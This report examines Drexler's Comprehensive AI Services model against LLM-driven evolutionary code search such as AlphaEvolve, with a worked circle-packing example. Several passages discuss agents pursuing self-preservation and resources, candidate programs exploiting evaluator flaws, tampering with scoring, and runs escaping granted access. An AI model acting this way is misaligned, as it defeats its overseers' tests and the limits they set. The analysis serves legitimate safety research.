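# Evolutionary search with a general language model as a test of comprehensive AI services

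## What the comprehensive AI services model claims

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of what advanced artificial intelligence could look like. In this model, general intelligence belongs to a large and growing collection of AI services, including one that develops new services, and no single system has to hold all of it. K. Eric Drexler set out the model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He wrote it as a series of shared documents between late 2016 and late 2018, largely in response to discussions among people who worked on AI safety and tended to picture advanced AI as a powerful agent.

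Newer systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can be used to test the comprehensive AI services model. They put a general language model inside a fixed loop. The language model writes candidate programs, an ordinary program scores them, and the loop keeps the best ones to build on. Such a system appears to be a service with a very broadly capable component. Drexler wrote the report years before such loops existed, so any judgment of them in his terms is an extrapolation rather than his own.

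A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and it writes by repeatedly sampling from these probabilities. A general model, or foundation model, is a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Google's Gemini, for example, can translate, summarize and write code with the same network, depending on the text a user gives it. Drexler had little of this in mind when he wrote his report, which came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general language model. In his later retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he says he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services.

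### The agent Drexler argued against

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Nick Bostrom examined the dangers in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the version of this scenario that came to dominate discussion, a unified agent improves itself and chooses its actions to maximize a goal about the state of the world. A unified agent is a single system that holds goals, plans and acts on them over an open-ended period.

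Bostrom worries that such agents would pursue similar subgoals even if their final goals were very different. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any long-range goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and controls more resources. Drexler recalls an example that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave around 1990, in which a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible chess has a reason to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery.

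Drexler accepts this reasoning but argues that the subgoals follow only from final goals of indefinite scope and duration. Bostrom also holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, which includes translating one sentence and then stopping. A system with that goal would waste effort by acquiring resources. The dispute is therefore partly about how a unified agent would behave, but mostly about whether anyone needs one to get the benefits of advanced AI.

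### What makes something a service

A service here is an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The wording comes from a wiki entry by Sotala (2020) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Drexler includes the same three bounds in his conclusions, but he often uses "service" to mean the task itself, performed for a client that may be a person or another program.

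Elsewhere in the report he says that when developers describe an objective, they normally bound its purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. Self-driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories. This longer list makes the definition much harder to satisfy than the slogan suggests. Any program that an operator can switch off after an hour runs in bounded time, but during that hour it may still have strayed from its purpose or affected other things.

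A system can be both a service and an agent. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria and also provides a service. Sotala also counts episodic reinforcement-learning agents as services. These agents are trained by rewarding their successes, in attempts that each have an end. The important distinction in the CAIS model is therefore between bounded tasks and open-ended goals, and a system that contains an agent may have either.

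In the comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, generality comes from the collection of services as a whole. When someone needs a task done that no existing system can do, development services build a system for it. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler compared the role of "comprehensive" in CAIS to that of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

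### Broad knowledge in a narrow task

Drexler uses machine translation to argue that these claims hold for systems that know a great deal about the world, as well as for narrow software. A system needs some chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, and an understanding of human motives to translate a novel. There is no obvious point at which more knowledge stops helping, so developers have a continuing reason to add it. Yet the finished system is a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and its job ends once it has produced the translation. In his 2018 talk, Drexler asked whether a translator with superintelligent-level knowledge of the world would be an agent, and answered, "I think not."

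Drexler's evidence came from Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017, which Google trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs from general text. One network with 278 million parameters handled twelve language pairs and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. In the network's internal encodings, sentences with the same meaning clustered together across languages, which Drexler took as a sign that the network represented meaning largely apart from any particular language. Although the systems had learned something broader than vocabulary, translation was still their only task.

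The translator stays on task for two separate reasons. First, its interface allows it to receive text and return only text. Second, developers select for good translations at low cost, so any capacity that a network uses for something else is a loss, and stronger optimization removes it. Drexler jokes that the parts of a well-optimized development system would have no time left to "daydream about world domination." He compares this specialization to vehicle design, where a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record.

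The second reason is weaker for a general model because its developers want it to be good at many things. The objection from general models starts from this weakness. The interface still limits such a model, but less so when the surrounding system runs the model's text output as a program. Drexler expected a wide range of tasks to follow the same pattern as translation, but he called the extent of that range an open question.

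### Building a system and using it

People learn by doing, but Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate learning from performing a task. In reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system during training, and the trained system then performs its task without receiving any. Each released version of an AI system can be a fixed piece of software.

Drexler sees practical advantages in keeping a system's development separate from its use. A translation service does not need to include the tools used to build it. Developers can spend far more computation on building a system than any single use requires, and they can pool data from many deployed copies, as makers of self-driving cars do with their fleets. Most importantly, developers can test a stable product extensively before anyone relies on it. A system that rewrites itself in use is harder to test because it keeps changing.

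A real system can be checked for this separation fairly simply, by looking at what changes while it works. Changing the neural network's parameters would violate the separation outright. A growing store of past results is a milder case, but it still matters because Drexler lists control over what a system retains among the means of constraining it. A fixed model with a long memory can behave differently on the thousandth call than on the first.

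### Whether agents are worth building

Section 12 of the report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". In it, Drexler considers two arguments people have made that such agents are nearly unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI would become an AGI agent almost by itself. The second is that a unified agent would be so useful that nobody could resist building it.

Drexler disputes the claim that unified agents would be irresistibly useful. He argues that people want AI for particular tasks, such as driving a car, proving a theorem, or designing a spacecraft, and that none of these needs every possible competence. Meeting the whole range of demands requires a general ability to develop new competences, which development services supply. A unified agent would have to contain the same functions in a single opaque box. With separate components, developers can test each one on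 its own, run competing versions, and use one system to criticize another's proposals.

This claim is about incentives, and it assumes that composing services is no harder than building one system that does everything. In 2019 Drexler thought a unified agent was clearly harder to build, since somebody would have to fit every capability into it. A general model makes that less clear, and Drexler later conceded that general agents may be more directly accessible than he had thought. Even the original section is more qualified than its title. He writes there that AGI will probably arrive "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build it, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

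### Research that speeds itself up

The other supposed route to a unified agent is self-improvement. Drexler assumes that advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a few at a time. Since the parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks, he concludes that advances in AI will speed up AI research, including the research that produces further advances.

AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. None of these jobs requires universal competence, so different tools can automate different ones. The deduction does not require a machine that modifies itself, because the improvement is in the stock of technology that everyone in the field draws on. Drexler finds no part of this process that corresponds to a "self", and he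 describes agents as possible products of the research, not necessary components of it.

Drexler could cite early work, done by 2017, in which researchers used reinforcement learning to find better building blocks for neural networks and better rules for updating a network during training. In his 2018 talk, he said that automated systems were already outperforming human designers at one core part of network design, but that this was not revolutionizing the world. People still had to define each system's search space, and he expected this to continue for some time.

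The deduction shows that research could accelerate without a self-modifying agent, but it leaves open whether research will stay spread across separate systems. Drexler mentions that radically unsafe agent behavior might arise unintentionally in "tightly coupled configurations of R&D components". For that reason, a loop that improves the machinery it runs on deserves attention.

### Description and advice

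Drexler's slides label the framework "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". The descriptive claim is that AI development already produces applications for particular tasks, that developers already use AI services in the process, and that this pattern can extend to superintelligent-level performance across a comprehensive range of tasks. The prescriptive claim is that developers should deliberately keep to this pattern because it allows diverse, competing systems to check one another, which avoids the classic dangers of a self-modifying agent.

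Drexler calls the agreement between his description and his advice fortunate, since people adopt safety advice more readily when it fits the direction development is already taking. But if companies build unified agents anyway, the description fails and the advice may become more urgent. If services turn out to perform much worse than agents, following the advice means giving up a lot of performance, and Drexler can no longer argue that safety need not slow anyone down. The existence of a loop like AlphaEvolve slightly supports the description. Whether anyone should prefer such loops depends on how well they perform and whether they keep to their limits.

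### Two questions to put to a real system

Services are competitive if a loop around a general model matches or beats both purpose-built optimizers and free-running agents, at similar cost, on tasks that people care about. A purpose-built optimizer is a system designed and trained for one class of problem. A free-running agent is a general model with tools that decides its own sequence of steps.

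If evolutionary search with a general model loses, how much that counts against CAIS depends on what beats it. A win for purpose-built optimizers would count against putting a general model in the loop, but hardly against CAIS, because such an optimizer is itself a service of the specialized kind Drexler expected. If free-running agents win, the fixed loop looks like a poor design, but the agents may still have had one task, a budget and a deadline, which would make them services by his definition. Agents would refute section 12 only if they won because nobody bounded their task or duration, so that people were paying for the open-endedness itself.

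In this report, services stay bounded if each run (one use of the loop on one task) ends within its budget, uses only the machines and information that its operators gave it, and has no effects beyond the result it delivers and the side-effects they allowed. This must remain true as the model inside becomes more capable. A run that obtained access nobody had granted, or acted on outside systems to raise its score, would clearly show that services do not stay bounded.

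Evaluator exploitation falls in between. It occurs when a candidate program earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring program without solving the task. Even if the run stays within every limit on time and hardware, it misses its purpose. Drexler includes purpose in his list of bounds, so this counts as a failure, though a much less alarming one than a run that escapes its machine.

Drexler gives reasons to expect that a system can be kept within its limits. It cannot use information it never received, and operators can restrict what crosses its boundary without understanding what happens inside. He also describes a system that would not be contained, a reinforcement-learning system with read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. He warns that coupled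 services could develop agent-like behavior that nobody designed, and he left the conditions for avoiding this to further study. Easy tasks provide little evidence about any of these possibilities. Runs are informative when a strong search pushes hard against its limits and has something to gain by crossing them.

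## How an evolutionary search loop around a language model works

AlphaEvolve improves a computer program by repeatedly altering it, scoring the results with a program called the evaluator, and building on the better ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's white paper on the system, places it in the tradition of genetic programming, where researchers breed a pool of programs by mutating and recombining them. Older systems of this kind altered programs using hand-written rules, which were hard to design well. AlphaEvolve uses a language model instead. Because the model has learned from a great deal of existing code, it can make changes that nobody listed in advance, such as swapping one optimization method for another.

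One pass through the loop produces one new candidate:

```
database = [(seed_program, evaluate(seed_program))]

while programs_scored < max_programs and time_used < max_duration:
    parent, inspirations = sample(database)
    prompt = build_prompt(task, parent, inspirations)
    edits = model(prompt)
    child = apply(edits, parent)          # marked blocks only
    scores, feedback = evaluate(child)    # in stages
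    add (child, scores, feedback) to database

return the best program in the database
```

The body of the loop follows the pseudocode that Novikov and colleagues published. The two limits in the "while" line come from Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, which specifies the version Google sells. In practice, many passes run at the same time so that a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the rest.

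### What the user supplies

The user describes the problem in words, provides a starting program and writes the evaluator, a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers. The loop tries to make each number as large as possible, so if the user wants to minimize something, such as running time, the evaluator returns it with a minus sign. For a mathematical problem, the evaluator can be very short. For example, if the task is to find the largest graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property, the evaluator runs the candidate program to get a graph, checks that the graph has the property, and returns its size.

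The user puts special comment lines before and after each block of the starting program that the model may change. The rest of the code stays fixed. The program has to run, but it can be crude. In a Google Cloud tutorial, the task is to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. The starting program puts one circle in the middle, eight in an inner ring and sixteen in an outer ring. That makes only 25, and the last circle ends up in a corner with almost no room. The checks for overlapping circles are outside the editable block, so the model cannot rewrite them, but any flaws already in the evaluator remain.

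The user also decides whether the program writes down a solution directly or searches for one. Novikov and colleagues used search programs for many of their mathematical problems. Each candidate had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, and began from the best solution that the previous best candidate had found, so a run accumulated solutions as well as programs. The final solutions often came from a chain of different programs. Early programs made large gains from a poor start, and later ones made fine adjustments.

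Writing a good task description takes a lot of work, even though the list of inputs is short. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months revising their goals and constraints. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the results. The user's specification stays fixed within a run but may change a lot between runs.

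### From stored programs to a new candidate

Each pass begins with the program database, which holds earlier candidates and their scores. The loop picks one as the parent, which will be modified, and a few others as inspirations. If it always picked the highest scorer, the search could get stuck refining one mediocre idea, so Novikov and colleagues combined two older techniques for keeping a population varied. They did not publish the exact rule. In an island model, several groups of programs evolve mostly apart and occasionally exchange members. In MAP-Elites, the database sorts programs by some trait and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program competes mainly with other short programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips, gives program length and code complexity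 as examples of such traits.

Next the loop builds a prompt from the parent's code, the inspirations with their scores, and instructions on how to propose a change. The user can add equations, code or whole research papers. An optional feature called meta-prompt evolution lets the model write some of the instructions. The loop stores these in a second database and evolves them alongside the programs, so the model can influence how it is prompted later in the run.

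The model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage copied exactly from the parent and the new code to replace it. For very short programs, or where a small change would not be enough, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block instead. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the edits with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt includes the current version, which has an accuracy of 0.862, and an earlier one at 0.796. According to the model's reply, the network is small and might overfit, meaning that it would learn its training images too closely. The edits increase the number of processing blocks from three to six and replace the optimizer `adam` with `adamw`, a variant that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. The loop applies both edits and sends the new program to the evaluator.

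The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was faster and produced most of the suggestions, while Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. In the commercial version, the user can choose up to two models and set how often the loop calls each. Otherwise, the loop uses a default that Google updates as new models come out. According to Google Cloud, the default changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash on June 30, 2026, then to 3.8 Flash on September 29, and it is Gemini 4 Argon for experiments created from October 26. An experiment keeps the model it started with, but a user who repeats the same task a few months later with the same evaluator and settings may get a much more capable model without choosing it.

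### Scoring, keeping and stopping

Many candidate programs are broken, so running every one through the full set of tests would waste computing time. AlphaEvolve therefore lets the user arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three stages. The first checks, without running the code's core logic, that the program is well formed and contains nothing forbidden. A candidate that fails this check gets a penalty such as −10¹² and goes no further. The second stage runs the program in isolation and counts how many functional tests it passes. The third measures what the user cares about, such as speed or memory use.

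The second stage gives partial credit so that the loop can improve programs gradually. If the evaluator returned only "pass" or "fail", a program with one small bug would score the same as one that was entirely wrong. The evaluator can also return short messages, such as a note that two circles overlap, which are included in later prompts.

The evaluator is normally an ordinary program, but it can include a language model. Novikov and colleagues describe an option for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. A separate model call grades the candidate program, and the system either includes the grade with the other scores or uses it as a reason to discard the candidate.

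Published descriptions differ slightly on what enters the database. The pseudocode by Novikov and colleagues adds every new program with its results, while the homomorphic-encryption paper describes a version that returns only correct, top-ranked programs to the database. In both versions, selection works mainly through sampling, with higher-scoring programs more likely to become parents. To test how much accumulating programs helps, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time. The search then did clearly worse on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere. They averaged over only three runs per setting, but the effect is what one would expect if later candidates build on earlier ones.

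Limits set outside the model determine when a run stops. The commercial version stops after a set number of programs (100 by default, 100,000 at most) or a set time (one day by default, seven days at most). A run also pauses after a few hours of inactivity. The user can resume a paused run, or extend the limits and resume a finished one.

### Who controls each part

According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the commercial system's models, database, prompt builder and the code that connects them, while the user provides the evaluator. The evaluator runs on the user's own machines, which can be a laptop or a supercomputer, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). The table breaks down this division of work further for the basic design.

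| Part | Who or what fixes it | Does it change during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description and background material | User | No |
| Block boundaries and the code outside them | User | No |
| Code inside the blocks | User for the first version, model afterwards | Yes, with each candidate |
| Evaluator | User | No |
| Limits on programs and time | User, up to Google's maximum | No |
| Rule for sampling parents | Designers, with some settings for the user | No, but its choices depend on the database |
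| Contents of the database | Model (programs) and evaluator (scores, feedback) | Yes, it grows |
| Prompt template | Designers and user, plus the model under meta-prompt evolution | Only under meta-prompt evolution |
| Choice of models | User, or Google's default | No |
| Model's weights | Google, during training | No |

The last row matters for Drexler's separation between building a system and using it. The weights are the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts. In the basic design they stay the same throughout a run, though some related loops retrain the proposer as they go. The database changes during the run as it accumulates past results, stored as programs, scores and text. A person can open and read these, though reading thousands of programs would be hard.

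### From FunSearch to the open implementations

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the basic loop in 2023 with FunSearch. It evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, used small models trained only on code, and needed millions of model outputs. Each evaluation had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, could evolve entire files with hundreds of lines in any programming language, spend hours on one evaluation, and work with only thousands of outputs. It also benefited from larger models, which FunSearch had not. Other developers soon published open versions. In *OpenEvolve*, Sharma set out to match AlphaEvolve's result for packing 26 circles. *ShinkaEvolve*, by Lange and colleagues, reports a new best packing after only 150 samples. Its loop also learns during a run which of several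 models to call, which changes a part of the loop that the table lists as fixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended OpenEvolve so that one model call returns several different candidates, with more of them when progress stalls. Google has since turned AlphaEvolve into a commercial product and lists FunSearch as a legacy system.

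### A worked example: ten circle-packing records for $28

The loop can be much simpler than AlphaEvolve. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes one of about 400 lines of Python that ran overnight on a consumer PC. Sander reported ten new records in September 2026, having spent $27.72 on the language model.

The task is the same as in Google's tutorial, but with different numbers of circles. The goal is to fit N circles, which may differ in size, inside a square with sides of length 1 without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Two circles with radii rᵢ and rⱼ do not overlap if rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their centers. Packomania, a website that Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998, collects the best known packings. Sander chose twelve values of N: 26, 32, and ten from 101 to 114.

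His loop keeps one program, the champion, instead of a population database, and makes one model call per iteration. The model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, receives the champion's code, the scores so far and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes. It writes a complete replacement rather than a set of edits. The loop runs the replacement on all twelve values of N, with up to 120 seconds for each, and adds up the resulting sums of radii. If the total is higher than the champion's, the replacement becomes the new champion. Otherwise the loop discards the program but saves any packing that is the best so far for its N. In the pseudocode above, `sample(database)` would return the champion.

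The starting program, called the seed solver, begins with many random arrangements of the circles. It uses a standard numerical method to move the circles step by step and reduce a penalty for overlaps. Once the centers are in place, it calculates the best possible radii exactly, which is easy because the conditions on the radii are linear inequalities when the centers are fixed. The seed solver scored a total of 59.39.

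By iteration 4, the champion's total had reached 59.66. The model then proposed a replacement that started from hexagonal patterns, like the cells of a honeycomb, cut to hold exactly N circles. Random starts are unlikely to find such regular arrangements. The replacement also combined parts of different packings. It cost $1.00 and raised the total to 59.90, the largest gain of the run. Two iterations later, the model proposed removing some circles and rebuilding that part of the packing. That call cost $1.43 and did not improve the total, so the loop rejected the change.

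A packing counts only after a separate program has checked, with no tolerance for error, that all circles are inside the square and none overlap. The program also shrinks the packing very slightly to rule out rounding errors. It shares no code with the solver and calculates the sum of the radii itself, so a candidate cannot get a better score by reporting a false sum. Sander says that Packomania also accepted the ten results.

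However, the headline overstates the language model's contribution. According to Sander's results, the seed solver beat all ten records at iteration 0, before the loop had called the model, and the model only widened the margins. The final packings for these ten values of N exceed the old records by 2.59 in total, and Sander's figures imply that the seed solver alone achieved at least 2.0 of this.

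The old records were also weak. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* had no entries for any of the ten values on August 16, 2026, so the records that Sander beat had probably stood for only a few weeks. Some were clearly far from optimal. The earlier record for 102 circles was 5.055, but the site already listed 5.262 for 100 circles. Adding two tiny circles in the gaps of the 100-circle packing would have beaten the record for 102. All ten old records were lower than a sum already listed for fewer circles. N = 26 and N = 32 had attracted much more competition, and Sander's loop matched those records or came within a millionth of them, but did not set a new one.

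The run is better evidence of how the search behaves over time. The first five model calls cost $4.96 and raised the total by 0.57, while the remaining nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. A stopping rule that Sander designed afterwards would have ended the run after iteration 9, saving half the money with almost no loss. He also mentions a trial on mixed-integer programming (optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers), where the model failed to produce working code 75% of the time. The smooth progress on circles may therefore not carry over to harder tasks.

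### Why DeepMind calls it an agent

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve an "evolutionary coding agent". They introduce it in the context of recent systems that combine language generation with action, and it is an agent in that sense because the model's output becomes code, the code runs, and the results shape the next prompt without human intervention. Their overview diagram assigns the "What?" to the human and the "How?" to AlphaEvolve.

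Other documents describe the same system differently. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on its use in mathematics, calls it an evolutionary system. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* calls it a "specialized AI coding agent" but warns that it is not a general-purpose assistant for developers, and the API reference says that it works fundamentally as a hill-climbing algorithm. All three labels are accurate, since the first describes the whole loop, the second the product and the third the search method.

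Calling the loop an "agent" reveals little about its goals, because its target is a score that the user wrote. The surrounding code compares scores and picks parents by a fixed rule. The model receives a request to improve one program, answers it, and has no memory of the exchange unless the loop puts the result into another prompt. It does not choose the next parent or decide whether to run a test, as a free-running agent could. The model may still have acquired aims of its own in training, and calling the loop an agent or an algorithm does not settle whether it has. The loop can also be called an agent without ruling out that it is a service, since Drexler allows a system to be both.

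The boundary between the loop and a free-running agent can also shift in practice. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* offers "skills", for now limited to Python, that let a coding assistant configure an experiment, run it, monitor it and put the best result back into the user's code. A person can type a request to make a model faster, and the assistant guides them through the rest. The inner loop is unchanged, but an agent with much more freedom may now help choose the evaluator and the budget.

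## The case that such a loop is a service in Drexler's sense

The best case for calling AlphaEvolve a service comes from what Drexler wrote after 2019, when he had to explain how large language models, which are broadly capable, fit among bounded tasks. None of these texts mentions AlphaEvolve, but the arrangement he recommends closely resembles AlphaEvolve's loop.

### Plans that come from prompts

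In 2023 Drexler proposed the open agency model, a way of organizing AI systems for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Generative models propose many different plans, separate critics help select among them, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets. He contrasts this with a unified agent that does all these jobs itself.

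A language model produces varied outputs from a prompt and some random numbers, and users discard most of those outputs. A plan from such a model is only text, and nothing happens unless another part of the system acts on it. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, calls such plans "information artifacts, not commitments".

AlphaEvolve divides the work in much the same way. The goal reaches Gemini in a prompt, the candidate programs are the plans, and the evaluator is the critic. Many candidates score poorly and are never used to generate new ones. During a run, the system acts on a candidate mainly by executing it for a limited time. A person or another program puts the winner to use afterwards, in a separate step.

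Drexler argues that this arrangement makes several classic safety problems easier. An agent with its own goal may resist changes to it, while a generative model works on whatever goal the next prompt contains. An AlphaEvolve user who dislikes where a run is heading can stop it, rewrite the evaluator and start again, as mathematicians using the system did over many months.

The loop's plans are also open to inspection. Drexler points out that the components that carry out a plan must be able to interpret it, and that people may be able to as well, "with caveats". The loop meets the first condition automatically because a candidate program has to run. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. AlphaEvolve does less here by default, since a tangled program with a higher score beats a clear one unless the user also scores simplicity.

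In 2023 Drexler also considered systems that keep their past work, as the loop does. His example was an engineering system that treats each design job as a separate episode but adds its designs to a shared library. He thought this could be acceptable in a focused task, though it might be important for people to be able to audit the library's contents. The loop's database of scored programs is similar to that library.

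### A general model in a narrow role

Gemini is not one of the specialized systems that Drexler expected in 2019. But he explains in a note to the 2023 text that the open agency model describes roles and the relationships between them, without specifying what kind of system fills each role. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one extremely capable AI system could in principle fill every role.

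On this reading, AlphaEvolve remains a service when Google replaces the default model with a stronger one, because the model still receives a prompt about one program and returns edits to it. If that role is narrow enough, the system can count as a service even when the model is general.

Drexler argued, also in 2023, that even if one model can do everything, dividing the work gives people more places to inspect it and intervene. Division now takes little effort, since two similar roles may need only two different prompts, and cross-checks use computing time instead of salaried labor.

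The loop's output further strengthens the case, although Drexler does not make this argument himself. AlphaEvolve produces a program for one problem. The general model helps to write a circle-packing solver, for example, but the finished solver contains no language model and cannot translate a sentence. The loop therefore looks like one of the development services in Drexler's 2019 model.

Drexler came close to describing this in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in June 2025, a month after AlphaEvolve appeared. He argues that generality is becoming a specialized role, in which large models supply context, high-level reasoning and new ideas, and direct smaller models with deep knowledge of one field.

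Part of Drexler's argument is that smaller models take far less computation to train. The computation grows with a model's number of parameters, N, multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows in proportion to N, so the computation is roughly proportional to N². A model one tenth the size needs about a hundredth as much. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, which together would have ten times as many parameters. Drexler concedes that this leaves out other requirements. Building a good specialist model takes people who know the field, and they mostly work in universities, hospitals and engineering departments, so AI companies have found it easier to scale up general models.

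One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He expects large models to become "innovators and orchestrators", but in AlphaEvolve Gemini does only the innovating, while ordinary code does the orchestrating. This arguably makes AlphaEvolve easier to fit into his account than Biomni, since he warns that a model specialized in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities itself.

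The cost argument fits AlphaEvolve less well. The loop has no small expert models, and Gemini writes the specialized code itself. If a smaller model proposed equally good edits for some class of problems, then by Drexler's reasoning the loop should use it. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve already took a small step in this direction by using the faster Gemini Flash for most suggestions.

Drexler's model therefore allows a general proposer but does not require one. In another post, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he writes that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) mentions FunSearch and AlphaEvolve among the fragments of recursive self-improvement that are now engineering practice. Such recursion is consistent with Drexler's 2019 argument that research can speed itself up without a self-modifying agent. Critics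 can still reply that the general capability has merely moved inside one component.

### What the loop selects for

A narrow role helps only if the model stays in it. Drexler expects it to, mainly because developers select AI systems differently from how evolution selects animals. In his November 2025 post, he observes that biological evolution selects whole organisms. An organism that fails to maintain itself leaves no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else animals do. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training methods for task performance, and the training objective does not include the system's own survival. He therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a prompt or a role.

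AlphaEvolve is an awkward case for this argument because its loop is an evolutionary process. Drexler contrasts biology, where a failed organism contributes nothing, with neural network training, where even useless intermediate states carry information forward. The program database falls between the two, because whole programs succeed or fail but prompts can include feedback on what went wrong.

His conclusion still seems right for the basic loop. Gemini's weights stay the same while the programs evolve, and the loop selects programs by their scores. A circle-packing program can raise its score only by packing circles better, as long as it cannot tamper with the database or the evaluator. If it could, selection would favor tampering. The argument therefore depends on both what the system selects for and how well it isolates the candidate programs. Evolving the prompts as well, which is optional,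 calls for more caution because selection then acts on text that instructs a capable model.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can have goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on his series of posts, he admits that the title "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything" drops important qualifiers. Language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce these patterns when the context activates them. Reinforcement learning in interactive environments and designs that maintain a persistent goal can also produce goal-directed behavior. Drexler calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions and design choices, which people can change.

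AlphaEvolve's design removes one of these conditions because the model has no memory of its own in which to keep a goal between calls. But the user takes the model as Google trained it, so the model may still have tendencies that came from training.

Drexler is more worried about systems that do what people selected them to do and cause harm anyway. His examples are social media algorithms, which maximize engagement and produce addiction and polarization. An evaluator is also a metric that somebody chose, so this worry applies to AlphaEvolve even if Gemini has no goals.

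### The 2019 criteria and the loop's design

The table compares Drexler's 2019 criteria with the basic design of AlphaEvolve. Some matches follow from the design, and anyone with access to the code and settings can check them, while others depend on how the model and its programs behave.

| Criterion | What the design provides | Does the match follow from the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded result | A program, or the solution it finds, for the problem the user specified | Yes for the form of the result; whether it solves the intended problem needs evidence |
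| Bounded resources | A limit on the number of programs | Yes for the number of candidates; the user must limit the machines that run them |
| Bounded time | A limit on the length of a run | Yes, though the user can extend it |
| Development apart from use | Fixed model weights, and a finished program that works without the loop | Yes in the basic design, although the database grows; no if the loop retrains its proposer |
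| No open-ended goal | A score for one task, which the loop pursues only during the run | Yes for the loop's code; whether the model has other aims from training needs evidence |
| Bounded scope and side effects | Marked blocks for edits, and isolation if the user sets it up | Only in part; whether the isolation holds needs evidence |

The loop's resources and time are bounded, but not in the way Drexler usually has in mind. His translation system is finished once it has produced the translation, and optimization tends to make it use fewer resources. On most problems AlphaEvolve has no natural end, because a higher score is always better, so the search continues until it reaches a limit. Sander's much simpler loop spent most of its money on the last, tiny improvements. A limit is enough to make a run bounded, but the usual score doesn't reward a run for using less than the limit. A user who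 wants it to use less has to add a stopping rule or a penalty for computation.

Drexler's separation of development from use holds at two levels. Google develops the model that the loop uses, and the loop develops a program that other people can test and use without running the loop.

### One score and many critics

The loop fits the open agency model least well in how it selects candidates. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, several generative models compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems that identify problems and trade-offs. Drexler wants these critics to be diverse and independent, but AlphaEvolve often has a single evaluator, and nobody needs to look at a candidate until the run is over.

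Independent critics matter because a long search can turn up even a rare exploit. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. The chance of at least one exploit in a run of n candidates is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. For Google's default of 100 candidates, this is about 1%. For the maximum of 100,000, it is over 99.99%. Discarding most outputs does not help, because the exploit has a high score and the loop will probably keep it.

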